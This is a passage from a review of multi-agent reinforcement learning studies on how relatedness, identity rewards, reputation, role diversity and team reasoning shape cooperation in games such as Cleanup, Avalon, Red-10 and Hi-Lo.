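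An agent has on average five neighbours from its own community and four from others at η = 0.1, and one from its own and eight from others at η = 1. Members of different communities have an average similarity of 3/7, so the average similarity to a neighbour is about 0.75 at η = 0.1 and 0.49 at η = 1. An agent that takes the same action towards everyone gains by cooperating if this average is above c/b. The benefit b must therefore be more than about 1.3 times the cost c when relatives stay together, and more than about twice the cost when they are fully mixed.

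Agents cooperated more when dispersal was low and when b was large compared with c. They also cooperated more than agents without the inclusive reward, though some of those agents cooperated too.

*Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulation of evolution to test whether it is more useful to recognise relatives or to live near them. Up to 2,500 agents lived on a grid, each controlled by a neural network inherited from its parent with small random changes. The agents did not learn during their lives, and the simulation contained no reward. An agent could eat, reproduce, or give some of its energy to a neighbour. It could see which nearby agents were infants and which were its own offspring.

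The simulations made life harder for infants in several ways. Where infants gained more from being fed, agents fed others more, and directed more of the feeding to their own offspring than chance encounters would explain. The trend is clear, but the benefit to infants accounted for only about 12% of the variation in how selective the feeding was. The trend weakened when agents had no signal identifying their own offspring. It weakened considerably more when they had the signal but infants appeared at random locations instead of next to their parents.

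This makes sense because an infant beside an adult was probably that adult's own, and adults could still tell infants from other adults. Proximity can therefore largely replace recognition. But an agent that helps whoever is nearby has no group identity, even if all its neighbors are relatives, and it will also help any strangers who move in.

### An evolutionary reward with visible kinship

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier proposed a reward that counts surviving genes instead of adding up payoffs. At each step, a living agent receives

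r_i(t) = Σ k(i, j) (summing over all agents alive at the next step, including i)

where k, the kinship of two agents, is the same fraction of matching genes as h. When the agent dies, it receives a final reward equal to the discounted sum of what it would have gone on receiving for its surviving relatives. It therefore has a reason to leave them in a good position. Unlike the agents of Rosseau and colleagues, these agents could see their kinship with the agents around them.

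The main experiment had five families. Members of a family were genetically identical and unrelated to the other families. Agents gathered food, reproduced when they had enough, and could attack their neighbours and take some of their food. Early in training, they learned to attack everyone they met. As they got better at finding food and had more offspring, they met their relatives more often, and violence within families peaked. This violence then fell quickly as agents began to respond to kinship and lived longer than at any other stage. Later, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed their food on to the next generation.

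The agents evidently learned to use the information, but relatives were identical and strangers wholly unrelated, so kinship could only be 1 or 0 and was in effect a team label. Abrantes and colleagues also ran a version in which agents had 32 genes and each child took half of them from each parent, so kinship had 33 possible values. All the agents used a single policy, which became better at keeping the founders' genes in the population. Rosseau and colleagues do not consider this clear proof of social behaviour beyond teams, and a rising population is indeed weak evidence that agents treat a sibling better than a cousin.

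### Relatives need not form a group

A measure of relatedness tells an agent how much weight to give each of the others, but it need not divide the population into groups. Consider three agents with these genotypes:

- A: 1111
- B: 1100
- C: 0011

A matches B at the first two positions and C at the last two, so A has a similarity of 1/2 with each. B and C do not match at any position, so their similarity is 0. If b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation is the better choice when h is above 1/3. So A and B cooperate, and so do A and C, but B and C defect on each other.

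The group is hard to define here. Judging by whom each agent helps, A's group has all three members, B's consists of A and B, and C's consists of A and C. Abrantes and colleagues point out that teams cannot overlap in this way. If A is on a team with B and also with C, then B and C are teammates too, whereas in a family A can be related to both B and C without B and C being related to each other. A cut-off for relatedness would not solve the problem, because any cut-off low enough to count A and B as one group also counts A and C as one, and still leaves B and C unrelated.

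The problem disappears if relatives are close enough. Wherever B and C differ, at least one of them must also differ from A, so

h(B, C) ≥ h(A, B) + h(A, C) − 1

If A has a similarity of 0.9 with both B and C, then B and C have a similarity of at least 0.8 with each other, and the three behave much like a team. But if A has a similarity of only 0.6 with both, the similarity between B and C may be as low as 0.2.

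Rosseau and colleagues use these last figures to imagine what might happen when food is scarce. B and C would probably fight, and A might mediate between them, or side with one and help it wipe out the other. They see such possibilities as an advantage over fixed teams, but they have not yet run the experiment. Graded relatedness is more of a difficulty for a designer who wants agents to think of themselves as "we", because it gives each agent its own set of attachments. Some other mechanism has to set a boundary that the members agree on.

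### Relationships seen through noise

*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) gives agents an unclear view of their relationships. At the start of each training episode, the method randomly divides the agents into groups, some of which may have only one member. It then draws random weights for how much each agent values the rewards within its group, including its own, and scales them so that each agent's weights add up to 1. An agent may value a teammate's reward more than its own, and it gives no weight to the rewards of agents in other groups.

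Each agent then receives a noisy reading of every weight, including those between other agents, and a number indicating how noisy each reading is. The noise varies independently, so one agent may know a relationship exactly while its partner can hardly tell whether they are on the same side. An agent with a poor reading can still learn from how its partner behaves, since a partner that shares its reward has a reason to cooperate. Baker hypothesized that agents trained this way would learn to respond to what others do.

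In Baker's tests, each agent received only its own reward and knew this for certain, so any cooperation had to come from what it had learned in training. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma (with b = 4 and c = 2, and ten rounds in the test), agents trained selfishly always defected. Agents trained with random, uncertain reward-sharing relationships cooperated with each other. They also defected more against an opponent that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

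The uncertainty had to differ between the two agents. When both got identical readings with identical noise, they learned to defect. When the noise was equally strong for both but their readings differed, they learned to cooperate, though they often kept cooperating with an opponent that never did. When teammates nearly always shared rewards equally and knew their relationships exactly, they never learned to reciprocate. That setting resembles the clear team label of the earlier experiments, and Baker's result suggests that agents that can always rely on such labels have little reason to learn to judge a partner by its behaviour.

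#### Teams that form without shared rewards

Baker designed a game called Prisoner's Buddy to see whether agents would form teams. In each round, every agent either chooses another agent or sits out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2 points, and the agent it chose gains 1. An agent can have an incentive to leave its partner. If Alice and Bob are a pair and Alice switches to Eve, who also chooses her, Alice gets 2 points for the new pair and 1 more because Bob still chose her, while Bob loses 2.

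In games with five players, selfish agents formed no pairs and earned nothing. Agents trained with Baker's method formed pairs that often lasted almost the whole episode. Between rounds they could make choices that did not count, which helped by giving them time to find a partner.

The second game, Oasis, is a physical simulation in which three agents need food to stay alive and there is enough for only two. Each agent gains 1 point for every step it survives and loses 100 when it dies. Selfish agents died often, and the deaths were spread fairly evenly among them. After training with uncertain relationships, agents died less often, and in some runs a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. The other two had apparently joined forces to keep it away from the food, although the agents had no team label and no shared reward during the test.

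The agents had trained in separate groups, which probably explains some of their tendency to pair up. When Baker instead drew random weights between all agents, the pairs in Prisoner's Buddy were less stable. In Oasis, the agents needed millions of episodes to learn and did worse than agents trained in fixed teams of two and one. In Cleanup, the method achieved about as much reward as earlier ones, but random sharing was enough and the noise made no difference.

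### Working out who is on which side

In a *hidden-role game*, teams are fixed from the start, but some players do not know who their teammates are. Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, studied one such game, *The Resistance: Avalon*. In the five-player version, three players are on the Resistance team and two are spies. The spies know each other. One Resistance player, Merlin, also knows which team everyone is on, but the other two know only their own roles.

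The players vote on which two or three of them to send on a mission. Each player on the mission then secretly chooses whether it should succeed or fail. Resistance players must choose success, while spies may choose either, and a single vote to fail makes the mission fail. The resistance wins if three missions succeed first, and the spies win if three fail first. Even after three successes, a spy called the Assassin can still win the game for the spies by correctly guessing who Merlin is.

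There are 60 ways to assign the roles (five choices for Merlin, four for the Assassin and three for the other spy). The researchers' program, DeepRole, keeps a probability for each of them and updates it after every public event:

new belief ∝ starting belief × (0 if the events rule the assignment out, otherwise 1) × (probability that players with these roles would have acted this way)

Suppose players 1 and 5 go on a mission that fails. At least one of them must be a spy, which rules out the 18 assignments in which both spies are among players 2, 3 and 4. The other 42 remain possible to anyone watching. But if player 1 is on the Resistance, it knows it voted for success, so it can be certain player 5 is a spy.

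A successful mission is harder to interpret, because a spy can vote for success to gain trust. The last factor in the formula accounts for this by including how likely a spy would be to do so, which DeepRole calculates from a strategy it learned by playing against itself. To choose its own moves, DeepRole repeatedly simulates what might happen next and shifts towards the moves that would have done better, using neural networks to estimate each side's chance of winning.

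DeepRole was trained without data from human games, but it did well when it played with people on a public website. In games with four humans, it won 60% of the time, while a human in the same position won 48%. The difference is about twice its standard error, as DeepRole played only 80 such games. The results for each team are too uncertain to show that DeepRole was better on both sides. It did not send or read chat messages, which people use heavily in this game to accuse each other and defend themselves.

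When DeepRole played for the Resistance, its beliefs quickly settled on the right spies in games where three missions succeeded, and when three missions failed, it was often because DeepRole had not identified the spies. Serrino and colleagues estimate that five-player Avalon has at least 10^56 distinguishable situations, but *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) greatly reduces the game's size through simplifications and reports exact solutions for several versions with up to six players.

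*Classifying Ambiguous Identities in Hidden-Role Stochastic Games with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains agents to identify their teammates in Red-10, a four-player card game. Each player tries to get rid of their cards first, and those who hold a red ten are on one team. A player with one red ten does not know who has the other. One neural network estimates how likely each of the other players is to be a teammate, given the cards played so far. A second network produces a risk level, and the agent cooperates with another player only if its confidence that the player is a teammate is higher than that level. The agent then uses a policy trained for the resulting arrangement of teams.

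The full system won 72% of its games against a version without identification. The risk network contributed less, with the full system winning between 53% and 55% of its games against versions that used a fixed risk level. This may be because the network's main training target was the fraction of the round that had passed, so its output mostly tracks elapsed time. Agents cooperate freely at the start of a round, but near the end they trust only players they are confident about.

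Han and colleagues also add a training signal that they call an intrinsic reward. It increases with the agent's expected return and falls with its errors in identifying teammates. An agent thus benefits from knowing which group it is in, but not from the membership itself. Measuring these errors required knowing the true teams, so even here the agents relied on labels during training.

### How strong is the tie?

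In hidden-role games, an agent has to infer whether another player is a teammate or an opponent. It is harder to infer how much one agent cares about another. In Cleanup, an agent that keeps cleaning the river might give a lot of weight to the apples other agents collect, but it would behave the same way if its designer had rewarded it for clean water.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied when an observer can tell such explanations apart. They assume that each of the n agents in a group acts on its own reward plus a multiple of the others' average:

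R_i = r_i + λ_i·(average of the others' rewards)

An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, one with λ = 1 weighs the others' average reward as much as its own, and one with a negative λ gains when others lose. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer who watches the agents in only one group cannot determine their rewards, even if the observer already knows every λ. An observer who can watch each agent in two groups whose members behave differently enough can determine the rewards up to a constant, which does not affect behaviour. In the best case, this takes one extra agent and three groups. In their experiments, the method accurately recovered both the rewards and the values of λ.

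However, the model assumes that an agent's λ is the same with every partner. An agent with a group identity violates this assumption because it gives members more weight than outsiders. The model could allow a separate λ for each partner, but the observer would then have more to infer, and moving an agent to a new group may change the attachments the observer wants to measure.

An agent can understand its partner well without caring about it. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) separates the two in simulated agents that estimate, among other things, how cooperative a partner is and how much weight the partner gives to others. With a fairly empathetic partner, better estimates raised cooperation only modestly. An agent that gave enough weight to its partner's welfare cooperated nearly all the time, whether or not it kept improving its estimates.

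### Newcomers and changing teams

Agents that learn to recognise individuals have trouble with newcomers. In the 64-agent experiment of Rosseau and colleagues, an agent would have to learn from scratch how to treat a 65th agent, even if the two had the same genotype.

*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) examines this problem in experiments where agents choose their partners. Agents that can tell opponents apart can learn to treat each one differently, but this favours defectors at first, because a defector profits as soon as it has learned to exploit one victim, while a cooperator has to learn to protect itself from many opponents. When agents could see an opponent's last five or ten actions, they relied less on who it was and responded to its record instead. That should help with a newcomer that has already played against others, but not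 with one that has no record.

The evidence on complete strangers is limited. *ToMCAT* (2025) tests an agent that predicts how its teammate will behave. Given earlier observations of the teammate, the agent identified the teammate's type with near certainty from the start. Without those observations, the agent did better on average than the alternatives, but the difference was not statistically significant.

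There is even less evidence about agents that change sides. Han and colleagues motivate their method with relationships that change over time, but in Red-10 the deal fixes the teams for the whole round. Baker's agents get new relationships in every episode and keep them until it ends. In the work of Abrantes and colleagues, births and deaths change an agent's set of relatives during an episode, but an agent never leaves its family for another. An agent that has learned to trust a teammate in these conditions has had no practice in noticing that the teammate has switched sides.

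### False signals of membership

If agents help anyone who looks like a member of their group, outsiders can benefit from looking like members. Biologists have studied this with *tags*, visible marks that agents can use to decide whom to help. The extreme case is the *green-beard effect*, in which a single gene gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them help others with that mark. *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation* (2011) notes that, in models where agents mostly interact with their neighbors, inherited tags tend to increase cooperation, especially when there are many different tags. But the agents almost always defect against anyone with a different tag.

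Such cooperation is fragile because an agent can have the tag without the behaviour that usually goes with it. An agent that has the right tag but always defects receives help worth b from members and never incurs c. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a model by Jansen and van Baalen in which agents inherit tag and behaviour through separate, loosely linked genes, so one can change without the other. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) explains that "cooperate with anyone who has my tag" is not an equilibrium in a single prisoner's dilemma, since either player would do better by keeping the tag and defecting. In evolving populations, cooperation can still persist, but only because the mix of tags and strategies keeps changing.

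The inclusive reward avoids this problem in simulation because the designer calculates similarity from the true genotypes, which no agent can fake. If agents had to judge relatedness from something visible, they could be deceived, just as they can be with tags.

Judging others by their behaviour can also mislead an agent, even when nobody is lying. In Red-10, Han and colleagues' network tended at first to trust the player who had just played and distrust the one who played next. The next player has to beat the agent's cards, which looks like hostility whichever team that player is on. Han and colleagues say that human players have the same bias.

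But an agent that fakes membership through its behaviour at least has to set back its own side. A spy in Avalon gains trust by letting a mission succeed, and each success brings the Resistance closer to winning. If the spies let three missions succeed, they can win only by guessing who Merlin is.

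## Can agents be rewarded for living up to an identity?

Reward sharing gives an agent a reason to clean the river because other agents will then collect more apples. An agent with an identity could instead clean because it is a river cleaner and that is what river cleaners do. It would then be rewarded for cleaning even if its reward included none of the other agents' rewards.

### Identity as a source of utility

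Akerlof and Kranton's *Economics and Identity* (2000) turned this idea into an economic model to explain choices that make little sense if people care only about money and goods. For instance, graduates donate to their own university instead of looking for the charity that would do the most with the money.

In the model, each person assigns herself and everyone else to social categories, such as "man" and "woman". Each category has *prescriptions*, which lay down how its members should behave in different situations and may also describe an ideal member. A person's utility is

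U_j = U_j(a_j, a_−j, I_j)

where a_j is what she does, a_−j is what everyone else does, and I_j is her identity, or self-image. Her identity in turn is

I_j = I_j(a_j, a_−j; c_j, ε_j, P)

Here c_j is her assignment of people to categories, ε_j is her own characteristics, and P is the prescriptions. She gains *identity utility* when she acts as members of her category should or resembles the category's ideal, and loses it when she doesn't.

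Akerlof and Kranton avoid the word "norms" because economists often use it for rules that people obey to escape punishment. In their model, people follow prescriptions mainly to preserve their self-image, so they should follow them even when nobody is watching. Akerlof and Kranton think the minimal group experiments fit this account, because the participants must have attached some prescription to their arbitrary labels, or the labels would not have affected how they divided the money.

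The model leaves the form of these functions open. For a learning agent, the simplest version adds two terms to the environment reward:

R_i = r_i + g·f_i − ℓ·v_i

On each step, f_i is 1 if the agent does something its category prescribes, v_i is 1 if it does something its category forbids, and each is otherwise 0. The designer sets the gain g and the loss ℓ. The formula doesn't include other agents' rewards, so identity utility differs from reward sharing. Some researchers use "identity" to mean reward sharing. In *Modelling the Dynamics of Identity and Fairness in Ultimatum Game* (2024), for example, an agent identifies with other agents or groups at various distances and counts their payoffs as partly its own.

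### When other members break the rules

A person's identity can also suffer from what other people do. Akerlof and Kranton illustrate this with a small game in which everyone is in a category called Green, and Greens should do Activity One. Some Greens would rather do Activity Two, which is worth V to them. A Green who does Activity Two loses I_s in utility from identity, so if I_s is greater than V, she does not do it, whatever others do.

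If I_s is smaller than V, her choice depends on the other Greens. Another Green who sees her do Activity Two loses I_o, but can restore her own identity by responding, which lowers her own utility by c and the offender's by L. She will respond if I_o is greater than c, and the threat of a response deters Activity Two if V is less than I_s + L.

The original Cleanup has a suitable response, since an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. Suppose a river cleaner would gain 12 points by leaving to pick apples and lose only 3 in identity, so that it would leave if no one fined it. If seeing it leave makes a fellow cleaner lose more than 1 point of identity, the fellow cleaner will gain by imposing the fine, and the prospect of losing 53 points in total should keep the first cleaner at the river. Both agents would first have to learn all this by trial and error, whereas the economic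 model assumes they already know it.

A group that polices itself this way may be unpleasant to belong to. Akerlof and Kranton use the same mechanism to explain why male coal handlers at a power plant refused to train or help a female colleague. A designer who adds identity losses for other agents' behaviour gives agents a motive to punish, which is just as strong when the prescription is useless.

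### Cleaners and pickers who discover what they are

Tilbury and Hoey drew on this model when they proposed river cleaners and apple pickers for Cleanup, but unlike Akerlof and Kranton's Greens, these agents do not know their category at the start. The proposal specifies the difference in skill, but it only mentions incentives aligned with identity and gives no formula for them.

A picker's skill raises its reward directly, but a cleaner without a team still has to leave the river to earn anything. Tilbury and Hoey therefore use teams that share rewards so that cleaners can stay at the river.

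An agent can form a team, switch to another or belong to none, and a team can be as large as the whole population. Tilbury and Hoey planned to vary how often agents may switch, and to lock them into their teams after a certain time or number of switches. They also suggest that an agent may need several policies, such as one for acting alone and another for acting in a team of four.

They expected agents that discover their identities and form suitable teams to do better than agents without identities, but they were unsure whether agents could learn to do this. They also wanted to know how large the teams would become and what mix of identities they would contain. Their paper doesn't answer these questions. The agents in Tilbury's 2023 paper with Radke set their own credos but had no cleaner or picker identities.

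The mix of identities matters a good deal if identities are assigned at random. In Radke and colleagues' experiments with six agents, two cleaners were enough. If each agent had an even chance of being a cleaner, a group would have exactly two cleaners 23% of the time, too few 11% and more than it needs 66%. Agents in many of these groups might do best to ignore their identities.

Even if the plan worked, it would be poor evidence for identity utility. A cleaner in a mixed team would have reason to clean even without identity utility, because it is good at cleaning and gets a share of the apples. To test whether identity itself can motivate an agent, one would give all agents the same skills, leave out reward sharing, and reward only those labelled as cleaners for cleaning.

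### How large does the identity reward have to be?

Suppose that such a cleaner gains g each time it uses its cleaning beam at the river. Over the next 100 steps it can either stay in the orchard and pick apples or go to the river, where it has time to use the beam 50 times. For simplicity, ignore discounting and any apples that its cleaning would bring it later. If it could have picked A apples, it prefers to clean when

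50·g > A, or g > A/50

The number of apples depends on the state of the river and on how many other agents are picking. These figures are made up, but the pattern should be typical.

| Situation | Apples it could pick | Cleans if g is above |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty river, few apples | 4 | 0.08 |
| Clean river, crowded orchard | 10 | 0.20 |
| Clean river, orchard to itself | 20 | 0.40 |

With g at 0.15, the agent cleans when the river is dirty and picks apples when it is clean, as a designer would want. With g at 0.3, it prefers firing at clean water, which earns it a reward of 15, to picking 10 apples in a crowded orchard. With g at 0.5, it stays at the river even when it could have the orchard to itself, and the group loses 20 apples.

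A loss for breaking the rules makes the choice of g harder. If a cleaner loses ℓ for each apple it picks, an apple is worth 1 − ℓ to it, and the condition becomes g > A·(1 − ℓ)/50. With ℓ at 0.5, all three thresholds halve, so a g of 0.15 is too much when the orchard is crowded. With ℓ at 1, apples are worth nothing to a cleaner, and any positive g keeps it at the river permanently. In this case, Akerlof and Kranton's I_s is greater than V. The thresholds also change during training. An agent that has not yet learned to find apples gives up little by going to the river, so a reward that sends it there early on may be too small to keep it there later.

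A designer could instead reward the agent for each piece of waste it removes, so that firing at clean water earns nothing. But removing waste is not always useful. In the version of Cleanup that people played in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, apples grow at full speed as long as waste covers less than 30% of the river. An agent with this reward would keep cleaning below that level, which would only build up a small reserve of clean water. It would always have more waste to remove because new waste appears on about 60% of steps.

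Akerlof and Kranton's prescriptions can depend on the situation, so the designer could also tell cleaners to clean only when the river is more than 30% covered. But a designer who can write this rule and knows how many cleaners to appoint has already worked out how the group should divide its labour, so the identity reward only has to get the agents to follow that plan.

### A reward for keeping up with the group

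In the reputation study just mentioned, McKee, Hughes and colleagues tested a reward of a related kind. Each agent loses reward if it cleans less than the group average, and a little if it cleans more:

r_int = −α·max(c̄ − c_self, 0) − β·max(c_self − c̄, 0)

Here c_self is a running total of the agent's recent cleaning, in which a step of cleaning counts for half as much after about 23 steps, and c̄ is the group's average. Agents differed slightly in their weights, which averaged 2.71 for α and 0.18 for β. If the group average is 4, an agent at 2 loses 5.4 on that step, while an agent at 6 loses 0.36.

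As with identity utility, the agent has to meet a standard of behaviour, and what others earn does not matter. But here the standard comes from how the group behaves. If nobody cleans, everybody is average and nobody loses anything. If one of five agents then happens to clean until its total reaches 5, the average rises to 1. The other four each lose 2.7 on every step, while the cleaner loses only 0.7. Those four can reduce their losses by cleaning too, so a small amount of accidental cleaning can spread.

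The researchers trained two populations of 120 agents with this reward. In the identifiable condition, each agent observed how much every member of its group had cleaned. In the anonymous condition, it observed this only for agents within nine squares. The researchers also recruited 120 people, who played in groups of five under both conditions. When people were identifiable, each player had a distinct colour and everyone could see how much each of the others had cleaned. The table gives the averages per group and episode. A turn-taking score of 0 means that one player took every turn at the river, and a score of 1 means that all five rotated.

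| | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | People, identifiable | People, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's total reward | 604 | 339 | 1,227 | 982 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 | 396 | 337 |
| Turn-taking | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Being identifiable raised the total reward by 78% among the agents and by 25% among the people. The agents' and people's scores are not comparable because the people played longer episodes with different growth rates. The model correctly predicted that people would take turns more when identifiable and be less inclined to divide the river into territories, though both effects were smaller in people than in agents.

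These results are weaker evidence for the reputation reward than they may seem, because the agents had that reward in both conditions. The conditions differed in how much the agents knew about each other's cleaning. This knowledge might help a group even if its members did not care about reputation, because each could see whose turn it was. A third population with the information but not the reward would have separated the two effects. McKee and colleagues also point out that the agents received less intrinsic reward than environment reward. This was almost inevitable, since the reputation term can never be positive, and it does not show that the term had only a modest influence.

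Participants' own reports give some support to the reputation account. On a seven-point scale, their concern about what others thought of their cleaning averaged 4.0 when they were identifiable and 1.8 when they were anonymous. But this is concern about being seen, whereas Akerlof and Kranton's prescriptions should also affect people in private. Any effect of self-image would show up in the 337 steps of cleaning that groups still did when anonymous, but there it is hard to distinguish from self-interest, because people needed a fairly clean river to earn anything.

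The reputation reward penalises any agent that departs from the average, so it pushes all five agents to do the same amount of cleaning, and they take turns. Cleaner and picker identities would instead push them to specialise permanently. The reputation reward would heavily penalise a full-time picker, although the best groups of Radke and colleagues consisted of full-time pickers and cleaners. Comparing cleaners only with other cleaners could turn this reward into one for living up to a category.

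### Reputation without any added reward

People may also care about their reputation only because it benefits them. *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) tests whether this incentive is enough to make learning agents cooperate. At each step, agents meet random partners and play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Every agent has a public reputation, either good or bad, and sees its own and its partner's before choosing. A central judge then updates the reputations by a fixed rule. The agents receive only the game's payoffs, so a good reputation benefits an agent only if others cooperate more with agents who have one.

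Five rules for assigning reputations produced very different results in a population of 500 agents.

| Rule | Defects on a bad partner | Defects on a good partner | Cooperates with a bad partner | Cooperates with a good partner | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Cooperation |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Cooperation |
| Image Score | Bad | Bad | Good | Good | Defection |
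| Shunning | Bad | Bad | Bad | Good | Defection |
| All Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Defection |

Stern Judging and Simple Standing, the two successful rules, let an agent refuse to help a partner with a bad reputation and keep its own good name. Under Image Score and Shunning, an agent that punishes a defector this way gets a bad reputation itself. Under the successful rules, agents at first either defected on everyone or cooperated only with partners in good standing. Once enough agents cooperated in this way, the rest of the population quickly did the same. Stern Judging required fewer such agents than Simple Standing.

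The result depends on how the agents learn as well as on the rule. Agents are rewarded immediately for defecting but only later for a good reputation, so they must learn the value of reputation before defectors take over, and some learning algorithms worked much better for this than others. Earlier researchers were more pessimistic about reputation among learning agents, and Chiva Gil attributes their different conclusions to choices about how the agents learn.

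These results are preliminary and come from a very simple game, with a judge that sees everything and makes no mistakes. Extending them to Cleanup is planned, and will require rules for judging a long sequence of actions, such as whether an agent walking away from the river has done its share. Even so, the results weaken the case for explaining cooperation by an inner motive. If agents that care only about their payoffs will cooperate to keep a good reputation, then cooperation in a group whose members can identify each other doesn't show that they have internalised anything.

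Behaviour in one setting will rarely show which of these explanations is right. Villin and Dimitrakakis showed that an observer needs to see agents in different groups to work out their rewards. One could similarly move a trained cleaner to a group that cannot see what it does. If it cleaned only because of its reputation, it should eventually learn to stop, while an agent with an identity reward should keep cleaning.

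### Rewards for being different from one's teammates

Another branch of multi-agent learning also uses "identity" in its rewards, but there the word means an agent's number. Agents on a team often share a single neural network, which speeds up learning but tends to make them all behave alike. In a simulated football game, for example, they may all chase the ball. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reward agents for behaving in ways that reveal which agent is which. They measure this by the *mutual information* between an agent's number and its trajectory τ, the record of what it has observed and done:

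I(τ; id) = H(τ) − H(τ | id)

H(τ) is the uncertainty about what an agent will do when we don't know which agent it is, and H(τ | id) is the uncertainty that remains when we do. Suppose two agents each spend half their time at the river and half in the orchard. Knowing an agent's id then does not help predict where it is, so the mutual information is 0. If agent 1 is always at the river and agent 2 is always in the orchard, the id is enough to predict where an agent is, and the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two agents. It is also 1 bit if they swap places, or if agent 1 cleans the river while agent 2 stands in a corner.

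The intrinsic reward increases when an agent's number affects which action it chooses or what it observes next. Since the shared network is poor at producing different behaviour, Li and colleagues also give each agent a small part of its own, with a penalty that keeps this part from doing more than it needs to. In one test, four agents started in a central room and had to eat dots in four outer rooms. Each learned to go to a different room. Their individual parts mattered most when they were choosing a room, and the shared network mattered more once they were searching for dots inside it.

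The method also outperformed competing methods in three football scenarios and four very hard battles in the video game StarCraft II. In one battle of 6 units against 24, a single unit drew most of the enemy away and died while the other five defeated the remaining enemies. But being different did not help by itself. Without the penalty on the individual parts, performance fell to about the level of older methods, and the method had no advantage in two easier battles where all units can behave alike.

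*AIR* (Zhou, Zhang and Fan, 2024) trains a classifier to guess which agent produced a given trajectory. At some stages of training, agents favour actions that make them easier to recognise, which spreads them out. At others, they favour actions that mislead the classifier, which makes each agent try something new. It would be odd to call this living up to an identity, because agents sometimes benefit from acting out of character.

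Roles are somewhat closer to social categories, because several agents can have the same role and an agent can change roles. *R3DM* (Goel, Omama and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents into a fixed number of roles according to what they have done so far, then rewards them if their role makes a difference to what they do next. In the paper's example, two drones face two fires. Both drones have seen much the same things at the start, so a method that uses only past observations may give them the same role and send both to one fire. Goel and colleagues report win rates up to 20% higher than those of earlier methods in StarCraft II. The agents must act in distinct ways, but there are no prescriptions for what an agent with a particular role ought to do.

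These successes are therefore no evidence that agents can acquire a shared identity. The agents in all three studies receive the same reward for the team's result, so they have no conflict of interest for an identity to overcome. They lack a good way of dividing the work, and a reward for being different helps them find one. This reward also increases as agents become easier to tell apart from their teammates, whereas people who identify with a group tend to see themselves as similar to its other members. In Cleanup, where each agent keeps its own apples, such a reward might produce one agent that cleans and four that don't, but the cleaner would be rewarded just as much for any other habit that none of the others had.

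## Is sharing a reward the same as acting as a group?

The football players and StarCraft units in those studies all received their team's reward and still had trouble dividing up the work. Agents that want the same thing do not necessarily act together, and a very small game called *Hi-Lo* shows this without the complications of a football pitch. Two players each choose High or Low without seeing the other's choice, and they always receive the same reward:

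| | The other plays High | The other plays Low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 2 each | 0 each |
| **Low** | 0 each | 1 each |

Neither player can gain at the other's expense, so Hi-Lo is not a social dilemma, and reward sharing has no effect on it. If an agent puts weight w on its own reward r and 1 − w on its partner's, which is also r, it ends up with

w·r + (1 − w)·r = r

The inclusive reward of Rosseau and colleagues would multiply every payoff by 1 + h, so the better choice would stay the same. The guilt and envy penalties of Hughes and colleagues would always be zero, because the two players' payoffs are always equal.

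The players can still end up with the worse outcome. If an agent expects its partner to play High with probability p, then High earns it 2p on average and Low earns it 1 − p. High is therefore the better reply only if

2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3

An agent that is sure its partner will play Low should play Low too. Both playing Low is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only its own choice, although both would do better if both played High.

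Identity utility could solve this. If agents gained more than 1 in extra utility for playing High because members of their group are supposed to, High would be better whatever the partner did. But as with the river cleaners, the designer would already have to know which action is right.

### A change in who decides

A player who reasons as an individual chooses an action based on what the other player will probably do. In Hi-Lo, this reasoning is circular. Alice should play High if Bob will, and Bob will if he expects Alice to, so Alice has to work out what Bob expects her to do. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* describes a way to avoid this circularity, in which the players think of themselves as one agent, ask what that agent should do, and then each do their part. We already talk about groups as single agents when we say that a jury believes someone is guilty, even though a juror may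 privately disagree.

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed this idea as *team reasoning*, Sugden partly with the philosopher Natalie Gold. In Hi-Lo, a team compares four joint plans, which give each player 2, 1, 0 and 0. It can identify the best plan, both playing High, without predicting what either player will do. The payoffs are the same as before, but the pair now makes the choice instead of each player separately.

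Team reasoning also favors cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. With b = 2 and c = 1, the pair earns 2 in total if both cooperate, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. A player who reasons for the pair therefore cooperates, even if its own reward includes none of its partner's. But it earns 1 less than it would by defecting, and an agent that keeps learning from its own payoffs will tend to discover this. In Hi-Lo nobody gains by abandoning the best plan, so further learning does not undermine it. Team reasoning picks a good plan and reward sharing can remove the incentive to abandon it, so an agent in Cleanup probably needs both.

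Doing one's part is also risky if the other player may not be reasoning in the same way, a possibility that Bacharach took into account. Suppose that each player reasons as a team member with probability ω and otherwise plays Low. If the team's plan is High, each player earns on average

2ω² + (1 − ω)²

If the plan is Low, each member earns 1 for certain. High is the better plan only if ω is above 2/3, so a team whose members often fail to think as a team should choose Low.

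### Do learners need a "we" to choose High?

A sceptic can reply that learning agents find High without any of this. Untrained agents choose roughly at random, so each one's partner picks High about half the time. High then earns 1 on average and Low earns 0.5. Both agents shift towards High, and each shift makes High more rewarding for the other. Once a population has settled on High, newcomers earn more by choosing it too. A designer can also train the pair as a single learner that chooses among the four joint plans, although this comes close to building the group's point of view into the training.

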